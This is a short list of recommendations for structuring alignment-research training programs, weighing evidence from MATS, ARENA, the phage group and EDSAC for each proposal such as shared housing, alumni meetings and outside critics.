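- Help newcomers arrange somewhere to continue before they arrive. The histories of the phage group and EDSAC support this moderately well. MATS's extension figures add little, because MATS selects the people who stay.
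- Begin with a few open models and exercises that have known answers. Support is moderate for teaching technique and almost absent for changing careers, since ARENA has published mainly self-ratings.
- Hold a yearly meeting that former students and new ones attend together. The phage group's experience is encouraging, but it had so many other advantages that support is weak.
- House participants together, but invite critics from outside the field and give them time to question the projects. Support for shared living is weak to moderate. The case for critics rests on reasoning: a bad idea about phages could fail on a plate the next day, while a bad idea about alignment may survive for as long as everyone in the house believes it.
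- Include at least one model that behaves differently from the standard one. This rests on little more than Margaretten's virus and an analogy, but it would cost only a day or two of teaching.
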